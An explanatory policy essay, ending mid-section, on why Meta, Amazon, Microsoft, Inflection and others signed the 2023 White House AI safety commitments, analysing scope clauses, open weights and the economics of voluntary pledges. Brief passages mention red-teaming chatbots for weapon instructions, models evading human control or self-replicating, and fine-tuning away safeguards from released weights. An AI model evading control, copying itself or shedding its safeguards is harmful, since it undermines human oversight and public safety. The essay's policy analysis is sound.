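# Why companies as different as Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed the same AI pledges in 2023

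## The 2023 pledges and the companies that made them

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would follow eight practices intended to make artificial intelligence safer. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would start at once. On 12 September eight more companies, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, made the same commitments with a changed clause on scope. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth company on 26 July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major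 Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported this in one sentence of a long account of other AI policy.

Journalists and officials speak of these companies as signatories. No contract exists, though, and a company that breaks its word pays no penalty.

The companies that signed the July pledges were an odd mix. Meta was giving its language model away, and its best-known AI scientist doubted that AI threatened human survival. Amazon and Microsoft rented out computing power and sold other firms' models. Inflection was a young start-up. They all accepted the same text as OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress that spring to regulate AI.

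### What they promised

The companies made their pledges about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush of competing products. CNET's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House* recounts that in March 2023 more than 1,000 people in technology signed an open letter urging laboratories to pause development for at least six months. In May the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July the group had grown to seven companies. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* reports that administration officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders.

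The White House, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published the full July text. In one line each, the companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous and harmful behaviour, using both staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect proprietary and unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
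5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers only models more powerful than the company's own best.

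The pledges came with no metrics for judging the companies, and the White House could give no timeline for self-reporting or outside checks, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*. One official told reporters that the pledges would in some cases change what the companies were already doing, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. DeepLearning.AI thought the companies might already be following most of them. Both could be right, since a pledge that is routine for one company can be new work for another.

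### Terms of the argument

A foundation model is a large model on which companies can build many products, such as tools for translation, coding and customer service. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term, defining it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Training takes a lot of time and money, but copying the weights takes little of either, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. This is why commitment 3 concerns theft. Some developers choose to publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify, a practice called open weights. In a report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI among the developers that had done so, though not always with their most advanced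 models. The same company can therefore be open with some models and closed with others.

Red-teaming, the subject of commitment 1, means testing a system by trying to make it do harm or fail. A red team might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or check whether the chatbot can find security flaws in software.

A frontier model is a foundation model at or beyond the most capable level of its time. In 2023 the term was also tied to an argument for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month as the July commitments, uses it for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The paper argues that such models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear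 without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. Since nobody could predict which model would have dangerous capabilities, it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

The frontier-risk framing is the view that the most serious AI dangers come from the most capable future models and that policy should focus on them. Anderljung and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view and also call for urgent action on the risks of existing systems.

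One of their options is licensing, which would legally require developers to get government permission to build or release certain models. They compare it with the approval of medicines, and think it justified only for the riskiest work and probably excessive for the models of 2023. They also warn that regulation can increase the power of established companies. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are among the co-authors, with a note that authorship does not commit their employers. The July commitments contain no licensing requirement, but Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. Companies that signed were therefore endorsing a document centred on concern about those models, whether or not their own scientists shared it.

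### Where the seven stood that summer

The most convenient public evidence of opinion on extreme risk is the list of scientists and executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The trade publication CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, although his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did.

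The signatories can usefully be compared with the companies the White House chose for its May meeting and with those that chose to found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe frontier AI development. Ee and O'Brien date the Forum's founding to five days after the July announcement.

| Company | AI business in mid-2023 | Senior staff behind the extinction statement | At the May meeting | Founded the Forum |
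|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the GPT-4 model | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Search, the Bard chatbot, PaLM 2 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Manyika | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud services; AI in Bing and Microsoft 365 | Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection | A chatbot | Mustafa Suleyman | No | No |
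| Amazon | Cloud services; its own Titan models | Nobody reported | No | No |
| Meta | Social networks; Llama 2, free to download | Nobody reported | No | No |

Four companies say yes all the way across. Inflection shared their stated worry without belonging to their circle, and Amazon and Meta had neither.

The missing names are weaker evidence than they look. When *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked on Meta's absence, one reader asked whether the organisers had simply lacked contacts there, or whether some firms forbade employees to sign. Those who did sign spoke for themselves. The statement is also a poor predictor of who made the July commitments. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's new company, endorsed it, yet xAI was not part of the White House discussions, as CNET noted. Amazon and Meta made the commitments although none of their executives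 were known to have endorsed the statement, so companies plainly did not have to fear extinction to take part.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

These three companies serve as a comparison group, because the July commitments asked them to say in public roughly what they were saying already.

OpenAI called the White House process an important step in AI governance and said it would "continue to pilot and refine" practices for highly capable foundation models like its own. It also promised more research on assessing dangerous capabilities, which it said could help inform regulation. Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, presented the commitments as a contribution to laws that governments were already considering. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, including two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, so by signing the pledges OpenAI endorsed a framing that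 its own staff had helped to write.

Anthropic said less on the day. It told CNET by email that all AI companies "need to join in a race for AI safety", and promised its own plans on cybersecurity, red-teaming and "responsible scaling" within weeks. The last phrase suggests that it was already preparing further promises.

Google fits the group for a somewhat different reason. Its *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* mostly lists measures: a security framework for AI, an expanded reward scheme for people who find bugs, adversarial testing of models, principles dating from 2018, and watermarking soon to come. Several of these closely match individual commitments in the pledges. Hassabis and other senior people at Google had endorsed the extinction statement, but the company's own case for signing relied mainly on its practices, and the document does not mention extinction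 or catastrophe.

The three companies' signatures are easier to explain, though they may also have had motives other than conviction. They had few earlier positions to retract and, by their own account, were already doing much of the work they pledged. This explanation fits Meta less well and applies only partly to Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection.

### Reasons, interests and effects

Companies seldom publish the discussions in which they decide to sign something, and their public statements from July are hard to tell apart. OpenAI called the process "an important step". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the commitments "an important first step" in remarks that FedScoop printed. OpenAI is the company most associated with the frontier-risk framing and Meta the least, so statements this similar are little help in distinguishing their motives.

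Clegg's stated reason for Meta's decision was that the commitments would help establish guardrails for AI and give other governments a model to follow. That may be true, and Meta may have meant it, but any of the other signatories could have said the same.

On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed a licensing regime for highly capable models. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some experts and smaller competitors feared such regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, since newcomers would struggle with the cost of compliance. If they were right, Microsoft stood to gain from licensing, but that doesn't establish why Smith supported it. A person who sincerely feared powerful models could have asked for the same law.

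An effect is what happened, or might happen, because of the pledge. Axios observed that the commitments fell well short of bills then before Congress and "could be used as a rationale to slow-walk harder-edged legislation". If Congress had slowed down for that reason, every signatory opposed to new law would have benefited, including any that signed without considering that possibility. The most common mistake in this debate is to assume that a company planned such an effect.

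The argument over the extinction statement involved the same mistake. Many online critics called the statement an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its own favour. Defenders answered that most of the signatories were academics with no market share to protect. That is a fair defence of the academics, but it doesn't answer the charge against the executives who signed.

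A company can also have mixed motives. In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for help in setting safety standards. In Europe the same month, he said that OpenAI would leave the European Union if regulation went too far, then withdrew the threat two days later, as CIO Dive reported. Both positions could be sincere, since a company can believe that future models are dangerous, want a law, hope the law resembles what it already does, and dread the particular law on offer.

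Motives are easier to tell apart when they would lead a company to act differently. A company that signed out of fear of extreme risk should keep funding safety work that outsiders can't see, while one that signed for its reputation should do best on the promises that outsiders can check. Even a clear result usually rules out one explanation and leaves two or three possible.

Five kinds of evidence help explain why the companies signed, and each has a weakness. The text of the pledges shows what signers had to do, but a company could have almost any motive for making a promise that required little of it. Economic theory and older industry pledges show which firms tend to join such schemes, but not why a particular firm joined this one. Each company's record of products, investments and public statements bears more directly on its decision, though the company wrote much of that record for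 an audience. Compliance scores measure conduct, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose, and a firm may keep or break a promise for reasons that arose after it signed. Companies' responses to later, more demanding pledges and laws are a stronger test of their commitment. But by then the government, the market and sometimes the company's leadership had changed, so a refusal in 2025 is uncertain evidence of why a company signed in 2023.

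All five have the same gap, because the White House decided which companies to invite and has not published a list of those that declined. Apple's absence in July 2023 could mean that it was reluctant or that it had not been asked.

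## What the text asked of each company

The seven companies took on few specific new duties on the day they signed. Most of the concrete promises in the July text apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built such a model would never have to carry them out. Meta, Amazon and Inflection could sign without changing how they handled the models they already offered.

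### From four companies to seven

The White House began by meeting the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in May. Its readout of the meeting described the four companies as "at the forefront of AI innovation" (White House, 2023). According to SC Magazine, the meeting covered how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems are safe, and how to protect them from attack. The July pledges covered all three subjects.

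The White House had not invited Meta to the meeting. An official told CNN, in a remark that SC Magazine reprinted, that it was for companies then leading the field, "especially on the consumer-facing product side". Fortune (2023) called this a glaring omission, because Mark Zuckerberg had just described AI as Meta's largest single investment. If the official gave the real reason, Meta was left out because of how officials ranked its products, not because of its scientists' views on AI risk.

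*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, covers the weeks that followed. Officials told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document listing what they might agree to. Some critics later found the result toothless, and officials answered that it was what they could achieve in a month. The chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had explained the hurry in a podcast interview quoted by Gulf News (2023), saying that regulation could be slow and "we cannot afford to wait a year or two". Because the government needed the companies' consent and wanted it quickly, it couldn't insist on much that they disliked.

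It is unclear how Meta, Amazon and Inflection joined. The White House fact sheet of 21 July lists four chief executives at the May meeting and seven companies in July, but neither it nor the profile of Reed explains the growth. The order in which press reports named the companies doesn't show the order in which they joined, because a White House official had given reporters all seven names on 20 July. That day, Bloomberg Law's *AI Leaders Set to Accede to White House Demand for Safeguards* (2023) named only Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as expected signatories, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023) named Amazon and Meta the next morning. In a statement printed by FedScoop, Nick Clegg of Meta welcomed a "White House-led process". That wording would fit a company that had accepted terms drafted by others, though an executive might also use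 it after weeks of negotiation.

Microsoft (2023) published its own list of promises, dated two days before the announcement. One was a joint promise by the four companies from the May meeting to work with the White House and federal agencies to find or set up a forum that would recommend standards for evaluating safety problems and large-scale risks. The standards had to be definite enough for third parties to check, and the four would report their progress to the White House at the end of 2023. The text that all seven companies signed contains no such deadline. Perhaps the four had been talking for longer, or perhaps the common text left out whatever didn't suit all seven. Microsoft's document doesn't explain why the other three weren't part of the joint promise.

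The wording also seems to have changed late in the process. The draft that Gulf News reported on 20 July covered the most powerful existing models as well as more capable future ones, but the final text covers only the future ones. If the newspaper paraphrased the draft accurately, the change took GPT-4 out of the pledges, which helped OpenAI and Microsoft at least as much as it helped the three latecomers. None of these accounts reports that a company asked for the change.

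### Which models the pledges covered

The July scope clause covers only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A new text model therefore has to beat the strongest of its rivals, which Tim Fist, writing in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), took to be GPT-4. He pointed out that the pledges exclude every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also specialised systems without its breadth.

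The pledges applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they covered no model on the market on 21 July. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a note to clients from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also concluded that the pledges concerned only the next generation of models.

The clause is vague in two ways. It gives no measure of "overall more powerful", so a company whose new model was better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at conversation would have to judge for itself whether the model qualified. "Current" could also mean either July 2023 or the time of each new release. Under the first meaning, the clause will eventually cover every serious developer, while under the second it will never cover a company that always trails the leader by a few months. The list of named models suggests the first meaning, but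 nothing in the text confirms it.

The clause also limits the main duty in five of the eight commitments. This is easy to miss because the headline of each commitment is broad, and the restriction to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope" appears in the paragraph underneath.

| Commitment | Limit on the main duty | What a company without a new frontier model still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Major public releases of new models in scope | Continuing research on AI safety |
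| 2. Sharing information | None | Founding or joining a forum for shared standards |
| 3. Protecting weights | Unreleased weights of models in scope | Nothing specific |
| 4. Rewarding people who find flaws | Systems in scope | Nothing clear |
| 5. Marking AI-made sound and images | Public systems in scope, once the marking system exists | Work with others on a technical framework |
| 6. Public reports | Significant new releases in scope | Nothing specific |
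| 7. Research on harms to society | None | The whole commitment |
| 8. AI for social problems | None | The whole commitment |

The fourth commitment did not clearly apply at once, because the text promises bounties, contests or prizes "for systems within scope". Companies could instead add AI systems to a bug bounty programme they already ran, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the same limit applies to that option. The fact sheet that reporters received has no such limit. It refers to flaws in the companies' "AI systems" and to testing those systems before release, so anyone who read only the fact sheet would have thought the pledges broader than they were.

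The third commitment is a different kind of exception because it covers unreleased models. A company that already had a model stronger than GPT-4 in its laboratory on 21 July would have had to guard it from that day.

### Four models in July 2023

Meta released Llama 2 in the same week as the announcement. The scope clause excludes models that had already been released, so the pledges did not require Meta to red-team Llama 2, report on its limits or reward people who found flaws in it. Meta had also published the model's weights, so they no longer needed protection from theft. A successor would fall under the clause only if it outperformed GPT-4. Meta would then have to test it, publish a report on it and keep its weights secure until release, when it could publish them as before.

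If the duty to reward people who find flaws had applied to Llama 2, it would have worked less well there than at OpenAI. Michael Depp, also writing for CNAS, explained that a company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw once for everybody. People who have downloaded Llama 2 would each have to fix their own copy, and a carelessly handled report could alert attackers before everyone had done so.

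Amazon's Titan was clearly outside the pledges because it is on the list of frontier models that a new model had to surpass to be covered. Titan's successor would have to beat GPT-4 as well as Titan before Amazon owed any tests or reports, so Amazon could improve its models for years without reaching the threshold, provided that it stayed behind OpenAI. Amazon's other AI business was selling access to models that other companies had made, and the July text leaves open whether a seller has any duties of its own.

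Inflection had one main product, a chatbot called Pi. The list doesn't include the model behind Pi or Llama 2, but it only gives examples. The public could already use Pi's model, so it probably counts as released, and the pledges left Inflection free to run it as before. The next model mattered more for a young company. If Inflection overtook OpenAI, it would need outside testers, a public report, rewards for people who found flaws and a programme to detect theft by its own staff. Bill Drexel of CNAS suspected that newer laboratories in particular underestimated how hard Chinese spies would try to steal their models. The security promise could mean new work for such a company, although the scope clause postponed that too.

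Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure, its cloud service. GPT-4 was on the list, so the pledges did not cover it, whoever sold it. Microsoft's own document goes a little further and also covers OpenAI's later models. For OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft promised to refer customers to the red-team results that OpenAI publishes and to use OpenAI's system cards, which describe how a model behaves and where it fails. It promised to hire outside experts for "new and highly capable" models that it might train itself. Microsoft thus treated most of the testing of a resold model as the developer's job, and OpenAI had signed the same pledges.

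In July, then, the heavier duties covered none of the four text models on the list. The companies differed in how soon they might build a model that they did cover. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had three of the four listed models and were the most likely to build a more powerful one, so the heavier duties would probably apply first to the companies with the fewest objections. A doubter such as Meta would owe more only after it had built a better model than GPT-4, and by then it could easily afford the testing.

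### Duties that applied at once

The commitments on sharing information, researching harms to society and using AI to address social problems have no scope limit, and they applied to all seven companies from the first day. The red-teaming commitment also includes continuing research into how models reach their decisions and how to make models harder to misuse.

These promises are real but loose, because the text sets no budget, staffing level or date. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine put quotation marks around "generally" when they described the promise to support trust and safety teams. A company with thousands of researchers could point to existing work under each heading. The text also sets no minimum, so a start-up, which might otherwise find the promises a heavier burden, could satisfy them with a small programme.

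Joining or founding a forum was the most definite of the immediate duties, because outsiders could see whether a company had done it. Amazon, Meta and Inflection did not help found the Frontier Model Forum, but Ee and O'Brien thought they might still share information in a more limited way. Their absence did not break the pledge, because the text sets no deadline and companies can choose their forum.

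Ee and O'Brien also saw a possible benefit in this commitment. Some researchers had worried that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might stop AI companies from cooperating on safety. A White House endorsement could ease that worry. Any company that wanted to share safety information with its rivals therefore had a reason to sign, regardless of its views on catastrophic risk.

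For a company that thought fears about dangerous AI were overblown, the larger concession at signing was putting its name to a list of them. Signatories agreed to share information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" and, when testing models in scope, to give significant attention to weapons, hacking and whether a model can copy itself. But the same list includes bias and discrimination, and the seventh commitment is entirely about present-day harms. No company had to state how likely the dangers were or which mattered most, so Meta could agree to test for self-replication without accepting that anyone would ever build a model capable of it.

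### The freedom to publish weights

The weights clause could have kept Meta out, but its wording allows releases that the company itself approves. For models in scope, companies promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

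The most disputed phrase appears in the fact sheet but not in the commitments themselves. In the fact sheet, the companies agree that it is vital to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole". He argued that once weights are public, less responsible people can strip out the safeguards, and noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online a day after Meta's release. Fist explained that people do this by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) until the behaviour the developer had suppressed returns. He thought many of the other promises would lose much of their value if companies could publish the weights of frontier models.

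Ee and O'Brien read the wording more as an agreement to leave the question open. They noted that the companies disagreed sharply over open models and had reached no consensus, so the announcement doesn't cover how a company should decide whether to publish a model. They found a similar gap on testing. A company must red-team a model in scope, but the pledge does not require it to act on the results, show them to senior staff before launch, or let outsiders test the final version. A developer could find a serious problem, report it and release the model anyway while still complying with the pledge as written.

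Scharre's criticism is correct about the clause's effect, and it also helps explain why Meta signed. A clause restricting the publication of weights would have required Meta to give up a central part of its strategy. Under the clause as written, Meta only had to protect its weights from theft before releasing them, which it already had good reason to do. No published account shows whether the drafters chose the phrase with Meta in mind.

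### How long the pledges last

In the draft that Gulf News described, the pledges were to expire when Congress passed legislation on the same issues. In the final version, they last until regulations come into force. Those regulations need not come from Congress, though a law that has passed but not taken effect would not end the pledges. The text has no end date, so if no regulation ever comes, the pledges continue, at least on paper.

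Companies that disagreed about regulation could all accept this clause. Microsoft, which wanted licensing, could treat the pledges as a stopgap, while a company that did not want a new law could hope that a working voluntary scheme would make one seem less urgent. The White House wrote in its preface that managing AI would require new laws and enforcement, but none of the eight commitments obliges a company to support them.

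The pledges carry no penalty of their own, but a company that broke them might face some legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as a violation. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reports that Zients told NPR the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but adds that the White House had no exact outline for doing so. The risk gave companies a reason to sign only what they expected to keep, though it was small because a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken promises this loosely worded and limited to future models.

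### How much was already practice

Officials wanted the pledges to bring every company up to the standard of the most careful ones. Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023) reports that one official told reporters that some companies, including OpenAI, already used red teams, and that the commitments should get all of them to do something similar and then go further. If that was the aim, the scope clause worked against it. Companies behind the frontier were the most likely to lack red teams, but they had no duty to adopt them until they caught up.

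Some of the pledges cover things companies would do in their own interest. Fist wrote that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, so any company had a financial reason to protect the weights. He still wanted companies to prove they had met each promise, since a company can have a security programme that fails to stop a competent thief. Many of the promises in Microsoft's document are to "continue" existing work, and the company already ran a bug bounty programme.

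OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* reproduces the opening of Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column on the pledges, in which he called it a step forward that the seven companies had agreed to anything. He wrote that they were bitter rivals and developed AI differently, giving as his first example Meta's eagerness to share its models with outside developers. That is a fair point in the pledges' favour, although rivals find it easier to agree on a text that does not address their differences.

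The text leaves out several subjects that would have demanded more of the companies. Axios listed privacy rights, openness about training data, payment for copyrighted work and the effect of AI on jobs. A promise on copyright or training data would have applied to models already on sale and to all seven companies. The fifth commitment, on marking AI-made content, covers sound and images but not text, the main output of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Pi. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity. Ee and O'Brien noted technical obstacles to watermarking text and could not tell whether these or politics led to the omission.

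Other critics in July worried about who had taken part. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI should not lead the conversation about governing it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, expected large companies to shape the rules to their advantage while newcomers had no say. The text only partly supports his argument. A newcomer would have to build a model more powerful than GPT-4 before any of the expensive duties applied, so the pledges themselves were not much of a barrier to entry. Any advantage for the large companies would have to come later, if lawmakers based binding rules on a document that those companies had helped to write.

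### The September threshold

For the eight companies that joined in September, the White House text sets the threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", replacing the earlier list of models that included GPT-4 and Titan.

The September clause was much stricter for a company behind the frontier. Suppose its best model is half as capable as GPT-4 on some agreed scale and its next will be three-quarters as capable. The July clause would require no tests or reports for the new model, but the September clause would require both because the new model beats the company's own previous best. If Meta and Amazon had signed the September version, it would have covered the next Llama and the next Titan simply because they were improvements. The September document does not extend the new threshold to the seven companies from July, so for a time a smaller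 company could have more obligations for a modest model than Meta had for a better one.

The two clauses cover nearly the same models for the company in the lead, because its own best model is also the industry's best. They differ if it later sells a cheaper model that is stronger than GPT-4 but weaker than its flagship. Only the July clause would cover that model, and only if the threshold stays at the level of July 2023. The September test has no obvious starting point for a company that had never built a large model.

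The September text also softens the duties that came with the lower threshold. It recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teaming and information sharing must now be consistent with privacy law and a company's contracts. Testers need to look at weapons, hacking and self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Some change like this was probably unavoidable once the pledges covered ordinary AI models for business, since a company with a modest writing assistant would have little reason to test whether the assistant could help someone build a radiological weapon.

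## What economic theory and older industry pledges predict about who signs

A company can have good reasons to promise to guard against a danger it doubts. Economists and management scholars studied such promises long before 2023, mostly those made by companies that had pledged to pollute less. Their results suggest which AI companies would sign the 2023 pledges, and which signers would then change their behavior.

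### A rule for signing

A simple version of the decision needs four quantities:

- V, the value of taking part, such as goodwill from officials, reassured customers and a say in later rules;
- A, the cost of being the absentee;
- C, the added cost of compliance, meaning only the work that the company would not have done anyway;
- q, the chance that anyone holds the company to its promise.

The company signs if V + A > q × C.

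Belief in the danger is not one of the four quantities, so the same inequality applies whether a company's leaders fear human extinction or think the fear is silly. But belief can change the quantities. A worried company may value a pledge more because its rivals make the same promise, which raises V. It has probably already begun testing its models, which lowers C. So a believer is more likely to sign than a doubter with the same business, but the doubter will also sign if the promise is easy enough to keep or if not signing would be embarrassing enough.

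V can also be negative. A company that publishes its model weights might expect a document about dangerous future models to help people who want to restrict that practice, and it would have to set that loss against any goodwill.

Staying out of a voluntary programme can draw public criticism. Virginia Power did not join a climate programme that the US government launched with electric utilities in 1995. Nine months later, a non-profit group put it on a list of the nation's worst polluters and gave its absence from the programme as one reason (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). The risk of criticism grows as other companies sign, because a company is easier for reporters to single out when it is the only one of seven that hasn't signed than when it is one of five.

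The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars, and describe no real company.

| Company | V | A | C | q | q × C | Margin in favour of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weights developer | 2 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 4 | 8 |
| Cloud seller | 8 | 6 | 20 | 10% | 2 | 12 |
| Start-up | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 3 |

The imaginary open-weights developer gains little by joining, and its compliance cost is the highest of the three because strangers can alter its models after release. But it is large and much criticised, so people would notice its absence. The cloud seller benefits from signing because its business customers like reassurance. Few people would notice if the start-up stayed away, but signing costs it little. All three therefore sign, even if none of them believes AI is dangerous.

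If a stricter text multiplied every company's compliance cost by the same factor, the open-weights developer would stop signing first, at three times the original cost, followed by the start-up at four times and the cloud seller at seven. A higher chance of enforcement would have the same effect, because only the product of that chance (q) and the compliance cost (C) matters.

The order changes if the stricter text instead adds the same amount to every company's costs, as a compulsory outside audit might. The start-up then drops out first, once the added cost passes $30 million, followed by the open-weights developer at $80 million and the cloud seller at $120 million. A ban on publishing weights would make the open-weights developer drop out but wouldn't affect the other two. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but a company's refusal is usually better evidence of which cost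 it can't bear than of what its leaders believe.

The July text kept both C and q low, so even a small V or A was enough.

### The threat of a law

A pledge may be valuable to a company partly because it prevents a law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who negotiate knowing that the legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. With only one polluter, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and its strictness depends on how likely the law is. In an invented example, a company facing a law that would cost it $100 million should accept voluntary duties costing up to $20 million if the chance of the law is 20 per cent, and up to $60 million if the chance is 60 per cent. A strong enough threat can, but won't always, produce the level of clean-up that is best for society. With several polluters,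 each would like the others to pay for preventing the law, and the agreement may fail.

This free-riding limits how well the threat of a law explains any one company's decision to sign, because companies that stayed out would also benefit if the pledges made a law less likely. The benefit counts toward a company's V only to the extent that its own signature changes the odds. One chemical maker among hundreds could assume that its signature made no difference, but one AI company among seven could not. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that will face an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and find that some firms still have reason to join even though others free-ride. It is therefore normal for only some companies to sign.

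Companies can restrain themselves in response to the threat of public pressure as well as legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that organising and lobbying for regulation takes citizens time and money. An industry can therefore restrain itself just enough that citizens no longer think organising is worthwhile. The firms deter lobbying by leaving citizens better off, whereas in ordinary models of competition an established firm deters newcomers by making entry less rewarding. This works only if citizens see the restraint and expect it to last. Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using conservation group membership as a proxy for the strength of the threat, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater.

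*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to voluntary programmes, which offer companies modest help and good publicity, because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. Companies then join for the publicity, without facing the threat of a law. July 2023 looks more like this case, since officials expected legislation to be slow and a president can't promise companies that Congress won't legislate if they sign. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, which compares the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, finds that such agreements get carried out when regulators can credibly commit to them, and that divided power makes this harder. A weak threat of legislation would explain both why the text was mild and why doubters were willing to accept it.

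### Raising rivals' costs

A company may even welcome a costly rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, assume one dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that accept it. When the dominant firm raises the small firms' production costs, and perhaps its own, the small firms produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, even if no competitor closes. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

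Their condition can be put as a formula. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same,

price rise = fringe's extra cost per unit ÷ (1 + e ÷ (s × (1 − m)))

Here e measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, s measures how strongly the fringe expands when it rises, and m is the dominant firm's market share. If e = 0.4, s = 1 and m = 0.6, the divisor is 2. A rule that costs the fringe $4 a unit then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than $2 a unit. If buyers would leave at the slightest increase, the price can't rise and the strategy fails.

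A voluntary pledge places no burden on competitors that don't sign it, so the theory applies only to binding rules that might follow. Even for binding rules, AI fits the theory only loosely, because several large companies were competing for the lead in 2023. But free open-weights models limit what other developers can charge for theirs, so those developers have a commercial reason, whether or not any of them has acted on it, to favour rules that make open models more expensive to release.

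### Who joined the chemical industry's pledge

The best-known evidence on pledges without penalties comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association created in October 1989. The industry was unpopular after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that they appear in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

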